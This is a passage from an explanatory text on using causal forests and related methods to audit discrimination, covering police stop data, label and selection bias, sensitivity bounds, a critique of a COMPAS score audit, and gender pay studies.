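In this example, officers are harsher toward minority civilians both in whom they stop and in when they use force. But if the records don't show the seriousness of the offense, a causal forest grown on them would estimate that belonging to a minority lowers the risk of force by 5 percentage points, because stops for minor offenses bring down the minority group's overall rate of force.

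To correct for this, Knox and colleagues use an outside estimate of the share of minority stops that happened only because of race, which is half in this example. If those people had been white, officers would not have stopped them or used force. The other half would have faced force 30% of the time, the same rate as the white people who were stopped. The minority group's rate would therefore have been 15% instead of 25%, so race raised the risk of force by 10 points among the minority civilians in the records. This result depends heavily on the outside estimate, since the same records would imply an effect of 1 point if the estimate were 20% instead of 50%.

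They applied their method to New York City's stop records for 2003 to 2013. An analysis that ignored selection estimated that officers handcuffed about 10,000 Black and Hispanic civilians because of racial bias, compared with about 56,000 after correction. The correction also raised the estimated share of uses of force against these groups that were discriminatory from 10% to 39%. It assumes, among other things, that officers would also have stopped every white person they stopped if that person had belonged to a minority.

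Gaebler and colleagues regard selection as a familiar case of omitted-variable bias, so under their condition of subset ignorability the stop records alone would be enough. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, reply that this condition is implausible for police violence. The same officer decides whether to stop someone and whether to use force, and the officer's unrecorded suspicion influences both decisions. In the example, subset ignorability would require officers to be as violent toward jaywalkers as toward people who commit assault. They call the condition "knife-edge" because, in general, it holds only if separate biases happen to cancel exactly.

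They accept that it also holds if officers don't discriminate in making stops, or if no unrecorded factor influences both decisions. So the disagreement is largely about what the records contain. The condition is more plausible for a prosecutor working from a written file than for an officer on the street.

Selection can also exaggerate discrimination, as an undated online note titled *bias both ways* shows. In its example, half of the officers are diligent and half are lazy but violent:

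| | Minority civilians stopped | White civilians stopped | Force per minority stop | Force per white stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diligent officers | 60% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Lazy officers | 20% | 10% | 90% | 10% |

If each kind of officer has 1,000 encounters with each group, the records show force against 300 of the 800 minority civilians stopped and 60 of the 600 white civilians stopped, a difference of 27.5 percentage points. This overstates the true effect of race on force after a stop, which is 25 points, because violent officers made 25% of the minority stops but only 17% of the white ones. Knox and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that force is at least as likely in stops that would have happened regardless of race as in discriminatory ones. An auditor therefore needs some idea of why the extra stops happen to judge the direction of the bias.

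Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, estimate the ratio of the two groups' risks over all encounters. To do this, they multiply the ratio in the records by a bias factor, which is the odds that a stop involves a minority civilian divided by the odds that an encounter does. In the jaywalking example, the recorded ratio is 25/30, or 0.83. Police stop 200 minority civilians and 100 white civilians, but the two groups have equal numbers of encounters, so the bias factor is 2. The product is 1.67, the ratio of the true rates of 5% and 3%.

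In the New York data, Black civilians' risk of force was 1.29 times that of white civilians before the correction and between 13.6 and 32.3 times after it, depending on which survey Zhao and colleagues used to estimate who encounters the police. The corrected figures are rough because no survey counts encounters. The highest comes from a national survey, although Black people make up a larger share of New York's population than of the country's. Police may also patrol Black neighborhoods more heavily, which would make the true ratio per encounter lower.

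Breaking the figures down by precinct did not solve the problem. The precinct that covers Central Park has only 25 residents in the census, so most people officers meet there live elsewhere. Data on where people spend their time would help, and *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) stresses their importance in its own study of New York.

An auditor can't detect selection from the selected records alone. Comparing their makeup with that of all applicants, residents or drivers can suggest a problem. It's better to start with data from an earlier stage, such as everyone who applied for a job, or to find cases where the attribute couldn't have influenced who entered the data. For example, some researchers study traffic stops after dark, when officers can't easily see a driver's race, and others study officers' responses to road accidents.

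### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Label bias is an error in the recorded outcome that differs between groups. If an auditor wants to know whether race affects a risk score, the outcome is the score itself, and the file contains the exact score the court saw. Label bias becomes a problem when the auditor studies reoffending, because the records show only rearrests.

Suppose 40 of 100 Black defendants and 40 of 100 similar white defendants reoffend after release. Police catch 50% of the Black reoffenders and 30% of the white ones, so the records show 20 and 12 rearrests. A forest with rearrest as the outcome will estimate an effect of 8 percentage points, which is correct for rearrest, but the effect on reoffending is zero. If police caught the same share of reoffenders in both groups, label bias would not arise, but the records would understate any true difference. For example, if they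 caught half of the reoffenders in each group, a 10-point gap in reoffending would become a 5-point gap in rearrest.

Label bias can also make an accurate score look unfair. Imagine a score that flags exactly the 40 people in each group who will reoffend. Among people the police did not rearrest, it flags 20 of 80 Black defendants (25%) and 28 of 88 white defendants (32%). An auditor who treats rearrest as the truth would conclude that the score wrongly flags white defendants more often. A causal forest would show the same false gap if the auditor included rearrest in the covariates X and estimated the effect of race on the score.

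*The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in hiring, where the recorded outcome is often an employer's biased decision. In its constructed example, 100 younger and 100 older applicants did not get a callback. A hiring algorithm recommended 30 of the younger ones and 20 of the older ones, so its false positive rates differ by 10 points. The paper then corrects for age discrimination by removing 20 callbacks from younger applicants and giving 20 to older ones. The false positive rates become 45 of 120 for younger applicants and 5 of 80 for older ones, a difference of about 31 points.

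Sariola and colleagues could estimate how many real labels to change because their data came from an experiment that sent out about 40,000 fictitious résumés. The younger and older applicants had comparable qualifications by design, so their callback rates should have been equal. They estimated the effect of age for each résumé and changed the labels with the most extreme estimates until the rates matched. This can correct the overall rates, but it doesn't identify which applicants lost a callback because of their age. Ordinary hiring records don't allow even the overall correction, because the age groups in them may differ in qualifications.

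Without an experiment, an auditor needs a second measure of the outcome, such as a survey of people about their own offending. If none exists, the auditor can calculate how large the error in the recorded outcome would have to be to explain the result. In the rearrest example, the whole gap would disappear if police were 1.67 times as likely to catch a Black reoffender as a white one. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) develops a general version of this sensitivity analysis for fairness measures, covering selection as well as faulty labels.

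### When the recorded group is wrong

Many organizations don't record race, so auditors infer it from names or addresses. Errors in the inferred race, W, usually make the gap look smaller because each inferred group contains some members of the other.

For example, a firm has 1,000 minority employees and 9,000 others, and pays the minority employees $10 an hour less than similar colleagues. A method based on surnames correctly labels 70% of the minority employees and wrongly labels 5% of the others as minority employees. It therefore labels 1,150 people as minority employees, of whom 60.9% are labeled correctly. Of the remaining 8,850 people, 3.4% are minority employees it missed. The estimated gap is $10 × (0.609 − 0.034), or $5.75, assuming that the labeling errors are unrelated to pay.

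In a causal forest, the same errors can create variation that doesn't exist. The table applies the method to three branches of a firm with a true gap of $10 in each:

| Minority share of staff | Labeled group that truly belongs to the minority | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 22% | $2.16 |
| 10% | 61% | $5.75 |
| 50% | 93% | $6.93 |

The forest would estimate a gap three times as large in the most diverse branch as in the least diverse one. A ranking test on new data would confirm this pattern, because the new data would contain the same errors.

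The estimated gap can also be too large. If employers discriminate mainly against people with distinctive surnames, a method based on surnames will pick out the people with the largest gaps. If the method uses addresses, the estimated gap may include the effect of living in a poor neighborhood.

The best check is to ask a random sample of people how they identify, then compare their answers with the inferred labels. In the simple case above, dividing the estimate by 0.575 recovers the true gap. This factor depends on the minority share, so each kind of employee needs a separate correction. However, in a study of how managers treat people, the relevant variable is the race the manager perceives, so self-identification may be the less accurate measure.

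### How strong a missing confounder would have to be

An auditor can't test unconfoundedness but can calculate how badly it would have to fail to change a conclusion. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, derive a bound that works with machine-learning estimates of average effects:

|bias| ≤ ρ × √[R²_Y × R²_W / (1 − R²_W)] × S

In the simplest version, which assumes the same effect for everyone:

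- R²_Y is the share of the outcome's remaining variation that the missing confounder explains, once the model has used the treatment and the covariates.
- R²_W is the share of the treatment's remaining variation that the confounder explains.
- ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the confounder's influence on the outcome lines up with its influence on the treatment. The worst case is 1.
- S comes from the data. It is the standard deviation of the unexplained part of the outcome divided by that of the unexplained part of the treatment.

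Chernozhukov and colleagues apply this to 401(k) plans, where eligibility raised household wealth by an estimated $9,000 or so. Firms that offer a plan may differ from other firms in ways the data don't record, such as how much they add to their employees' savings. Chernozhukov and colleagues suppose that these differences explain 4% of the remaining variation in wealth and 3% of the remaining variation in eligibility. The square root is then √(0.04 × 0.03/0.97), or 0.035. Their results imply that S is about $119,000, so the bias is at most about $4,200. The true effect would then be at least about $4,800. Allowing for sampling error lowers this to about $2,500, so the effect would still be positive with this much confounding.

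The reported robustness value is 5.4%. If the missing confounder explains less than 5.4% of the remaining variation in both eligibility and wealth, it can't bring the lower confidence limit to zero.

Analysts judge whether such a number is large by comparing the missing confounder with covariates they do have, and the choice of covariate can determine the conclusion. In *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026), the estimated gender pay gap would remain even if an omitted confounder were as influential as marital status. *Bounds on direct and indirect effects under treatment/mediator endogeneity and outcome attrition* (2020) reports a less robust result for Americans who were aged 14 to 22 in 1979. An omitted confounder as predictive of sex as either of the two strongest mediators would make every estimated part of the pay gap insignificant.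 An auditor should choose the comparison before seeing how each option affects the conclusion.

Poor overlap makes an estimate more vulnerable to confounding. When effects vary, S for the average effect grows with the square root of the average of 1/[e(x)(1 − e(x))]. That average is 4 if the groups are equally large at every x, and 51 if one group makes up 2% of the people at every x. The bound on the bias from an equally strong confounder is about 3.6 times as large in the second case.

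The bound applies to averages over everyone or over a group the auditor names, not to the forest's estimate for a single profile. The conclusion can also be weaker for a group than for everyone. In the 401(k) study, the lower limit fell slightly below zero for households in the second-lowest quarter of incomes.

Other data can sometimes reduce the guesswork about unrecorded factors. In *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024) studied whether patients at equally high risk were equally likely to receive Paxlovid, a Covid-19 drug. Because doctors may see signs of risk that the records omit, the researchers estimated risk from data collected before the drug existed, when decisions about prescribing it could not have affected the outcomes. They concluded that unrecorded factors as strong as important recorded ones could not explain the racial inequity in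 who received Paxlovid.

### Small groups and repeated searches

A large dataset can still contain few members of a protected group. Suppose a firm has 10,000 employees, 500 of whom belong to a minority. A tree grown on half of the data has about 250 of them, and honest splitting leaves about 125 for estimating effects. If the tree has 100 leaves of 25 people each, the average leaf contains 1.25 minority employees, and about 28% of the leaves contain none.

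Discrimination confined to one department is hard to find when that department has few minority employees. Suppose one department pays its ten minority employees $10 an hour less than similar colleagues, and the other 49 departments have no gap. Each tree has only two or three of those ten people to choose splits with. If pay among similar employees has a standard deviation of $15, separating this department from the rest adds 1.96 to the split's score, Δ. Noise adds about 1.9 on average to the score for separating any of the 50 departments, so one of the other 49 will usually have the highest score.

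As a result, the forest estimates the gap for someone in the discriminating department mostly from people in other departments. If only 20% of the weight stays within the department, the estimate is about $2 instead of the true $10. Estimates that barely vary are therefore weak evidence that every department treats people equally.

The auditor could instead estimate the gap in each department directly. With ten minority employees and 190 others, the standard error is about $4.90, so a gap of $10 would be just large enough to be significant at the 5% level. But running 50 tests raises the same problem as reading many confidence intervals at once. If no department discriminated, two or three would still show a significant gap on average. Each false finding would also look serious, because only gaps above about $9.50 are significant here.

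A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, prevents most false findings. But it raises the gap needed for significance to about $16, so the auditor would miss the real $10 gap about nine times in ten. Searching half the data and testing on the other half also avoids false findings, but it leaves only about five minority employees per department for the test.

Auditors can do better by testing fewer groups. They may be able to use complaints or a change of management to pick two or three departments before anyone looks at the pay data. Pooling departments under the same manager would also help if that manager sets pay for all of them. An auditor who finds no gap should report how large a gap the test could have detected. In this firm, a single planned test of one department would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about $13.60 an hour.

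## A causal forest audit of the COMPAS risk scores

COMPAS is commercial software that estimates how likely a person is to break the law again. American courts and probation departments use its scores to help decide whom to release and how closely to supervise them. The maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), explains in its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) that each score ranks a person from 1 to 10 against a reference group of other offenders. Someone who scores 4 looks riskier than about 30% of that group and less risky than 60%. Scores of 1 to 4 usually count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

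Most research on COMPAS uses data that ProPublica journalists collected in Broward County, Florida. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how they obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014. Each defendant assessed before trial had at least three scores, for the risks of reoffending, violence and failing to appear in court. The journalists built the criminal histories separately, by matching names and birth dates to about 80,000 court records. Among defendants who were not rearrested within two years, COMPAS had given 45% of the Black defendants a medium or high score, compared with 23% of the white defendants. Critics replied that comparing these error rates is misleading when the two groups have different rates of rearrest.

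### The estimates

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, try to address that criticism by comparing the scores of similar people. The treatment is being Black, the control group is everyone else, and the outcome is the COMPAS score. Their dataset has 60,789 rows, of which 44.5% describe Black people. They say they control for characteristics such as criminal history, socioeconomic status and location.

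The audit uses a causal forest alongside two other methods, FACE and FACT, from *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Khademi, Lee and colleagues, 2019). FACE ("fair on average causal effect") requires the average effect of the protected attribute to be zero over the whole population. FACT requires it to be zero over the protected group. These correspond to the average effects over everyone and over the treated that grf can report.

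Khademi and colleagues estimate FACE by weighting. Each person's weight is their racial group's share of the whole population, divided by its share among people with the same covariates. Suppose 60% of people with a certain profile are Black, compared with 44.5% overall. Each Black person with that profile gets a weight of 0.445/0.60, or 0.74, and each of the others gets 0.555/0.40, or 1.39. After weighting, every profile has the same racial mix. A weighted regression of the outcome on race and the covariates then gives the effect.

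FACT is estimated by matching each member of the protected group to the most similar person outside it, then running a regression on the matched people. "Similar" can mean that the two people have close propensity scores. A caliper discards matches that are too far apart. Mahalanobis matching also compares the covariates themselves, allowing for their spread and correlation.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report these estimates:

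| Method | Effect of being Black | Standard error | Effect of being Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACE | 0.1901 | 0.0148 | 0.0931 |
| FACT, nearest neighbor | 0.1590 | 0.0163 | 0.1980 |
| FACT, nearest neighbor with caliper | 0.1242 | 0.0175 | 0.0819 |
| FACT, Mahalanobis with caliper | 0.1755 | 0.0164 | 0.0974 |
| Causal forest | 0.1242 | 0.0163 | 0.0528 |

The audit concludes that race causes the average Black person to receive a score 12% to 19% higher than otherwise similar people. Its range for Hispanic people is 5% to 9%, which leaves out the nearest-neighbor estimate of 0.1980.

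The paper treats the agreement between methods as evidence of a causal effect. But all the methods assume unconfoundedness given the recorded covariates, so a missing confounder could bias every estimate in the table in the same direction. The agreement mainly shows that the result doesn't depend on one way of adjusting for those covariates.

### Percentages or points

The meaning of an estimate of 0.1242 depends on the outcome used. If the outcome is the score itself, being Black adds 0.12 of a point on the ten-point scale. If the outcome is whether the score is high or low, being Black adds 12.4 percentage points to the chance of a high score. If the outcome is the logarithm of the score, being Black raises the score by about 12%, but the article mentions no logarithms. It does convert scores to high or low for some analyses, with a cutoff between 5 and 6 in the main text and between 4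 and 5 in an appendix.

The standard error helps to distinguish these readings, because it is in the same units as the estimate. The article gives the scores a mean of 3.58 and a standard deviation of 2.62. For a simple comparison of 27,051 Black rows with 33,738 others, the standard error is 0.0082 times the standard deviation of the outcome:

| Outcome | Meaning of 0.1242 | Standard error of a simple comparison |
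|---|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 10 | 0.12 of a point | 0.021 |
| Logarithm of the score | about 13% higher | at most 0.009 |
| High or low score | 12.4 percentage points | at most 0.004 |

The reported standard error of 0.0163 is about what we would expect on the ten-point scale if the covariates explained about 42% of the variation in scores, but it is at least four times too large for a high-or-low outcome. The results for marital status fit the same pattern. The forest's standard error is 0.029, while a simple comparison of married people with others would have a standard error of 0.031 on the ten-point scale and at most 0.006 for a high-or-low outcome.

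The figure 0.1242 is therefore most likely in points. This is an inference from the published tables, and very poor overlap could also produce a large standard error. If the figure is in points, the estimates for Black people range from 0.12 to 0.19 of a point, or 3.5% to 5.3% of the average score. A full point corresponds to a tenth of the reference group, so 0.12 of a point moves a person up by about one percentile.

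### Three rows for each assessment

The article's table of variables shows that each type of score (reoffending, violence and failure to appear) makes up a third of the dataset's rows. The public COMPAS file has 60,843 rows, exactly three times 20,281, according to Fairness Measures' *Datasets and Software for Detecting Algorithmic Discrimination*. The article's dataset is only 54 rows shorter, so it almost certainly has three rows for each assessment, and some people had more than one assessment.

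Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe the outcome as the likelihood of reoffending, but a third of the scores predict whether someone will miss a court date. The forest's estimated effect of race, 0.1242, is an average over three different scores, and the effect on each could be larger or smaller.

It also affects the standard error, because a person's three scores share many causes. The article doesn't mention clustering, which would account for rows that come from the same person. If each person's rows together carried no more information than a single row, the standard error would rise by a factor of about 1.8, to 0.03. The estimate would still be more than four standard errors from zero, so clustering is unlikely to change the conclusion that the adjusted gap is positive.

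Clustering also matters for the forest's out-of-bag predictions. Without it, a tree that leaves out a person's violence score may still have used that person's reoffending score, so the predictions aren't fully independent of the outcomes they are supposed to predict.

### Who is in the Hispanic group

The estimates for Hispanic people probably describe a different group. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report that a logistic regression predicts high or low scores with 82.6% accuracy for Hispanic people, 88.0% for everyone else and 84.85% overall. The overall figure is the average of the other two weighted by group size, so the "Hispanic" group must make up about 58% of the data. The same calculation for Black people gives 44%, which matches the reported share.

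But Broward County's records put each defendant in a single racial category, and only 55.5% of the rows belong to people who aren't Black, so a Hispanic group of 58% must include some Black defendants. The variable most likely identifies people who are Black or Hispanic. If the forest used the same variable, its estimate of 0.0528 compares Black and Hispanic defendants, as one group, with everyone else. ProPublica, using separate categories, found that Hispanic defendants were less likely than similar white defendants to receive a medium or high score for reoffending.

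### Covariates that may be missing or misplaced

The table of variables includes sex, year of birth, marital status, language, legal status, custody status and the agency that did the assessment. It has no count of prior arrests or convictions, and no measure of income, education or neighborhood. Legal and custody status give some information about a person's current case but little about their record. These omissions are hard to reconcile with the statement that the analysis controls for criminal history, socioeconomic status and location.

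The main database of ProPublica's *Data and analysis for 'Machine Bias'* includes these defendants' criminal histories, but the variables and the number of rows in the article match the separate file of scores. In ProPublica's regression, each prior arrest raises the odds of a medium or high score by about 31%. If Black defendants have more prior arrests, a forest without this covariate will attribute the resulting difference in scores to race. That is acceptable when estimating the total effect of race, but not when comparing people with the same record.

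The table also includes a recommended supervision level from 1 to 4. According to Northpointe's description of its pretrial software, the failure-to-appear scale also calculates such a recommendation. In New York, officials read one of four levels off a grid of the reoffending and violence scores (Lansing 2012, *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Need Assessment Study*). Broward County may use a different rule, but the level probably follows from the scores there too.

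A covariate that follows from the outcome can hide most of an effect. Here is a made-up example with 100 Black and 100 white defendants who are otherwise alike:

| Score | Supervision level | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low | 40 | 20 |
| 4 | Low | 30 | 20 |
| 6 | High | 20 | 35 |
| 8 | High | 10 | 25 |

The average score is 4.0 for white defendants and 5.3 for Black defendants, a gap of 1.3 points. But the gap is 0.14 among people with low supervision and 0.17 among those with high supervision. A forest that includes supervision level in X would estimate an effect of about 0.15, because it would compare people at the same level, whose scores are already similar.

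The article doesn't list the forest's variables, but its other results suggest that the supervision level may have been among them. Its logistic regression predicts high or low scores with 86% accuracy, which would be surprisingly good for a model with age, sex and marital status but no arrest record. The small effect of race also needs explaining, since Cofone and Khern-am-nuai find that Black people in the data are about twice as likely as others to have a high score. If the forest included the supervision level, the true gap among otherwise similar people could be much larger than 0.12 of a point. Leaving out prior arrests probably pushes the estimate the other way, and we can't tell from the published results which error is larger. Rerunning the forest without the supervision level, and then with prior arrests added, would show how much each choice changes the estimate.

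### What the calibration test can show

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write that a causal forest's estimate doesn't directly come with statistical properties, so they use grf's calibration test to judge its significance. This is wrong, because grf's function for average effects returns a standard error, and their table includes one. Their estimate of 0.1242 is about 7.6 times its standard error of 0.0163, which makes it highly significant if the standard error is right.

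The calibration test, which compares the forest's predictions with the data, gave coefficients of 0.9826 for the average effect and 0.5955 for the variation. The paper concludes from the first that the estimate "is likely correct." But a value near 1 shows only that the forest's average matches the average gap in these data after adjustment for these covariates. The test uses the same covariates as the forest, so it can't detect whether one is missing, such as prior arrests, or whether one is a consequence of the outcome.

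The coefficient of 0.5955 (standard error 0.068) is clearly above zero, which suggests that the gap varies between people, and clearly below 1, which suggests that the forest exaggerates the variation. Some of this variation may just be between the three types of score. A causal forest is most useful for finding which defendants have the largest gap, but the published tables give only the average effect.

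### How strong the case remains

Other evidence also suggests that Black defendants received higher scores than others with similar records. ProPublica's regression did include prior arrests, along with age, sex, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person was later rearrested. Its coefficients imply that a white man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior arrests and no later rearrest had an 18% chance of a medium or high score, compared with 26% for a similar Black man. This supports the direction of the forest's estimate but not its size, and it doesn't establish whether race is the cause.

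COMPAS calculates scores with a formula, so the word "cause" needs careful interpretation. Lansing lists the inputs to New York's score for reoffending as current age, age at first arrest, the rate of past arrests, and scales for criminal involvement, problems with education or work, and substance abuse. Race is not on the list. If Broward County's version is similar, two people with identical inputs get identical scores whatever their race, so a forest with every input in X should estimate an effect of zero. A positive estimate means some inputs are missing from X and differ between the groups.

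That doesn't make the scores fair. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a formula based on past arrests will give them higher scores without using race. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's main argument is similar. They say a model trained to predict rearrest, a biased measure of reoffending, will learn to treat characteristics associated with being Black as signs of risk. They add that a fairer model may look less accurate only because the measure of accuracy is biased too. The argument is plausible, and it doesn't depend on whether the forest's estimate is 0.12 of a point or 12%. But it needs evidence about how arrests differ from offenses, which the forest can't provide because its outcome variable is the risk score.

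The forest also can't support their claim to have separated bias in COMPAS's training data from bias that the model adds. They call the Broward data the training dataset, but the outcome in it is COMPAS's own output. According to the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS*, the reference group came from assessments in 2004 and 2005, years before the Broward scores. To measure what a model adds, they trained a logistic regression on the Broward scores. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high score in the data, and 2.66 times as likely in the regression's predictions.

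That increase may come partly from turning probabilities into yes-or-no predictions. Suppose 60% of people with one profile have high scores and 40% of people with another do. The most accurate yes-or-no prediction is "high" for everyone with the first profile and "low" for everyone with the second, which turns a difference of 20 percentage points into one of 100. This is a danger when an agency acts on such predictions, but the increase doesn't show that COMPAS, which reports ten levels of risk, increased the disparity by a similar amount.

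### What a high score does to jail time

Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, also applied a causal forest to the COMPAS data, but with the score as the treatment. They estimated how a score above 4 affects the number of days a defendant spends in jail. Race is one of the covariates, along with sex, age, juvenile offenses, prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge, so the analysis avoids the dispute over whether race can be a treatment.

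The audit used the estimates to compare the actual scores with two alternatives. The "affirmative action" scenario lowers every Black defendant's score by one point and raises every white defendant's by one. The "perfect predictability" scenario gives a 10 to everyone who was rearrested within two years and a 1 to everyone else.

| | Affirmative action | Actual scores | Perfect predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
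| Black defendants scoring above 4 | 49% | 59% | 52% |
| White defendants scoring above 4 | 47% | 35% | 40% |
| Rearrested, among Black defendants above 4 | 67% | 64% | 100% |
| Rearrested, among white defendants above 4 | 55% | 60% | 100% |
| Average days in jail, Black defendants | 49.1 | 53.0 | 65.9 |
| Average days in jail, white defendants | 36.9 | 29.5 | 42.9 |

Predictive parity, a common definition of fairness, requires that people with high scores reoffend at the same rate in each group. By this standard, the affirmative action scenario is the least fair and perfect prediction is completely fair. But the racial gap in jail time is about 12 days under affirmative action and about 23 days under both the actual scores and perfect prediction. Inequality among all defendants is also greatest under perfect prediction, where the range of the middle half of jail times grows from 25 days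 to 60. Kasy and Abebe conclude that a change can make an algorithm fairer by this definition while making people's lives less equal.

The results depend on unconfoundedness, which the paper calls a strong assumption. A judge may know about a defendant's drug problem or lost job, which also raises the score. The forest's estimated effect of the score would then include jail time that the judge would have imposed anyway.

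The figures for perfect prediction are also puzzling. Fewer Black defendants have high scores in this scenario than now, so their average jail time should fall, but it rises by 13 days. This may be because jail time can't be negative. In the paper's histogram, the estimated effects of a high score range from about 70 to 90 extra days in jail. Taking 80 days away from someone who served 10 can remove only 10, while a newly high score adds the full 80. If so, part of the increase in inequality comes from how the calculation handles short stays. The affirmative action scenario also raises some scores and lowers others, but its results for each group have the expected sign.

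The units of the first study's estimate matter when the two studies are combined. Suppose a high score adds 80 days in jail and both forests' estimates are causal. If being Black raises the chance of a high score by 12.4 percentage points, it adds about 10 days to the average stay. If it raises the score by only 0.12 of a point, it adds about one day, because roughly a tenth of Black defendants are at each score level, so about one in 80 is pushed over the cutoff.

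## Causal forests in studies of pay and hiring

Studies of pay usually rely on records of real employees, while studies of hiring can use experiments that randomly assign an applicant's apparent sex, race or age. Researchers have applied causal forests to both kinds of data, mostly to find where the gaps are largest.

### Academic salaries in North Carolina

Zhang and Hannig (2026), in *Evaluating Gender Wage Inequality in Academia using Causal Inference Methods*, estimated the effect of being a woman on the 2022 salaries of 12,039 tenure-track faculty at North Carolina's 16 public universities. Their covariates were rank, years since hiring, six broad fields, three types of university, and the i10-index, which counts a researcher's publications with at least ten citations. They took the index from Google Scholar, where only 41% of the faculty had a matching profile, and their main results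 cover those 4,982 people. The table shows how much less women earned than comparable men, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Faculty with a profile | All faculty |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 11.7% | 12.8% |
| Linear regression | 7.1% (5.5 to 8.8) | 8.8% (7.7 to 9.9) |
| Matching on propensity scores | 6.6% (4.3 to 8.8) | 6.0% (4.3 to 7.7) |
| Weighting by propensity scores | 6.2% (4.5 to 7.9) | 8.1% (7.0 to 9.2) |
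| Causal forest | 6.0% (4.3 to 7.6) | 5.9% (4.3 to 7.4) |

Among faculty with a profile, the forest's estimate is the smallest, but the differences between methods are well within the margin of error. The methods also average over different people, since matching averages over the women and the forest's estimate uses overlap weights.

The forest and regression estimates differ more for all faculty than for those with a profile, probably because of the missing data. Zhang and Hannig filled in each missing index with the average for colleagues who were similar in, for example, sex, field and rank. Men and women of the same rank and field would then have different filled-in values, which would reveal their sex. Their propensity scores in the forest would be close to 0 or 1, so overlap weighting would give them almost no weight. The standard errors support this explanation. For faculty with a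 profile, both methods had a standard error of 0.0039 (in units of log salary). For all faculty, a group more than twice as large, the regression's standard error fell to 0.0027 but the forest's only to 0.0036. The forest's estimate of 5.9% therefore probably describes mainly the faculty with profiles.

Every adjusted estimate compares people of the same rank and field. Rank is a mediator, like grade in the earlier pay example, so the 6% estimate is closer to a direct effect than a total one. Zhang and Hannig instead call rank a confounder because hiring and promotion determine which positions women hold.

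Their tables allow a rough calculation of how much this matters. Among faculty with a profile, women were 15 percentage points less likely than men to be full professors, who earned about 50% more than similar assistant professors. Differences in rank alone would make women's average pay about 5.5% lower, nearly as much as the gap that remains within ranks, so an audit that left out rank would find a much larger gap. Women were also more likely to work in medicine and health, which pay well. The mix of fields raises their average pay by about 1.8%, so an audit that left out field would find a slightly smaller gap.

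The forest's estimates of the gap for individuals range from 4.7% to 7.7%. The gap is about 7% in medicine and health and about 5.5% in the natural and social sciences. Zhang and Hannig take this as evidence that the gap varies, but they report no calibration test or check on held-out data. If the faculty with profiles have the same mix of fields as the whole sample, a direct comparison of these two groups would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a difference of 1.5 points could easily be noise. Medicine and health is also a broad category. If it includes both surgeons and nursing professors, and a larger share of the surgeons are men, the gap could be larger there even if universities treat men and women in the same specialty equally.

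Zhang and Hannig calculate that a missing confounder would have to explain at least 8.5% of the remaining variation in both sex and salary to make the regression's estimate insignificant. They find this reassuring because years of work and the i10-index explain much less. But those two covariates are weak comparisons because each explains less than 1% of the remaining variation in salary, while working in medicine and health rather than the humanities explains about 24% of that variation. A missing confounder such as medical specialty could therefore easily explain enough of the variation in salary, though it would also have to be strongly related to sex.

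### Where the gap is largest in Hungary

Takács and Vincze (2023) had much more data for finding variation in *Where is the pain the most acute?*. They studied full-time employees of Hungarian firms with at least 20 staff in 2008, 2012 and 2016. Their covariates were age, education, occupation, years with the firm, and the firm's size, sector, region, ownership and collective agreements.

To ensure overlap, they dropped everyone with a propensity score below 5% or above 95%. This removed 22% to 27% of each year's sample and left about 76,000 to 84,000 people. It also raised the unadjusted pay gap. In 2016, men earned about 14% more than women before this step and 25% more after, because many of the people removed were low-paid men in heavily male jobs.

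In the trimmed data, the forest estimated that men earned 14.8% more than comparable women in 2008 and 13.2% more in 2016 (95% interval about 12.8% to 13.6%). The calibration test's coefficient for variation was between 1.26 and 1.42. This is strong evidence that the gap varies, and it suggests that the forest underestimates how much. In 2016, the gap was about 6% in the fifth of employees with the smallest predicted gaps and 33% in the fifth with the largest (95% interval 30% to 36%).

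To compare the groups with the largest and smallest gaps, Takács and Vincze divided the data at random 100 times. Each time, they grew a forest on one part and used it to rank the people in the other. In 2016, the share working for firms with more than 250 employees was 63 percentage points higher in the group with the largest gaps. The share with more than ten years at the same firm was 37 points higher, and the share at foreign-owned firms was 34 points higher.

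They conclude that the gap is exceptionally large for people aged 30 to 50 without a degree who have spent more than five years at a large, foreign-owned manufacturer in western or central Transdanubia. Their figures for 2016 don't support their claim that this gap is much larger than the one in the most affected fifth. The average predicted gap was about 23% for these people and 33% for the most affected fifth. The forest's tendency to understate variation explains only part of the difference.

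Takács and Vincze suggest that large employers with few local rivals can underpay women because women find it harder than men to change jobs. Their results fit this theory, but their occupation variable has only five categories, and one includes both office clerks and machine operators. At a large factory, the forest may be comparing female clerks with male machine operators. The researchers decline to interpret the gap as a causal effect of sex, because they think unrecorded confounders are likely.

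### Looking for variation with regression

A flexible regression can also look for variation in the pay gap. In *Closing the U.S. gender wage gap requires understanding its heterogeneity*, Bach, Chernozhukov and Spindler (2018) applied double lasso to the 2016 American Community Survey. Lasso is a regression method that drops covariates if they add little to its predictions. Double lasso runs it on both pay and the variable of interest, which makes it less likely to omit an important confounder. They found that the size of the gap depended mainly on marital status, children at home, race, occupation, industry and education.

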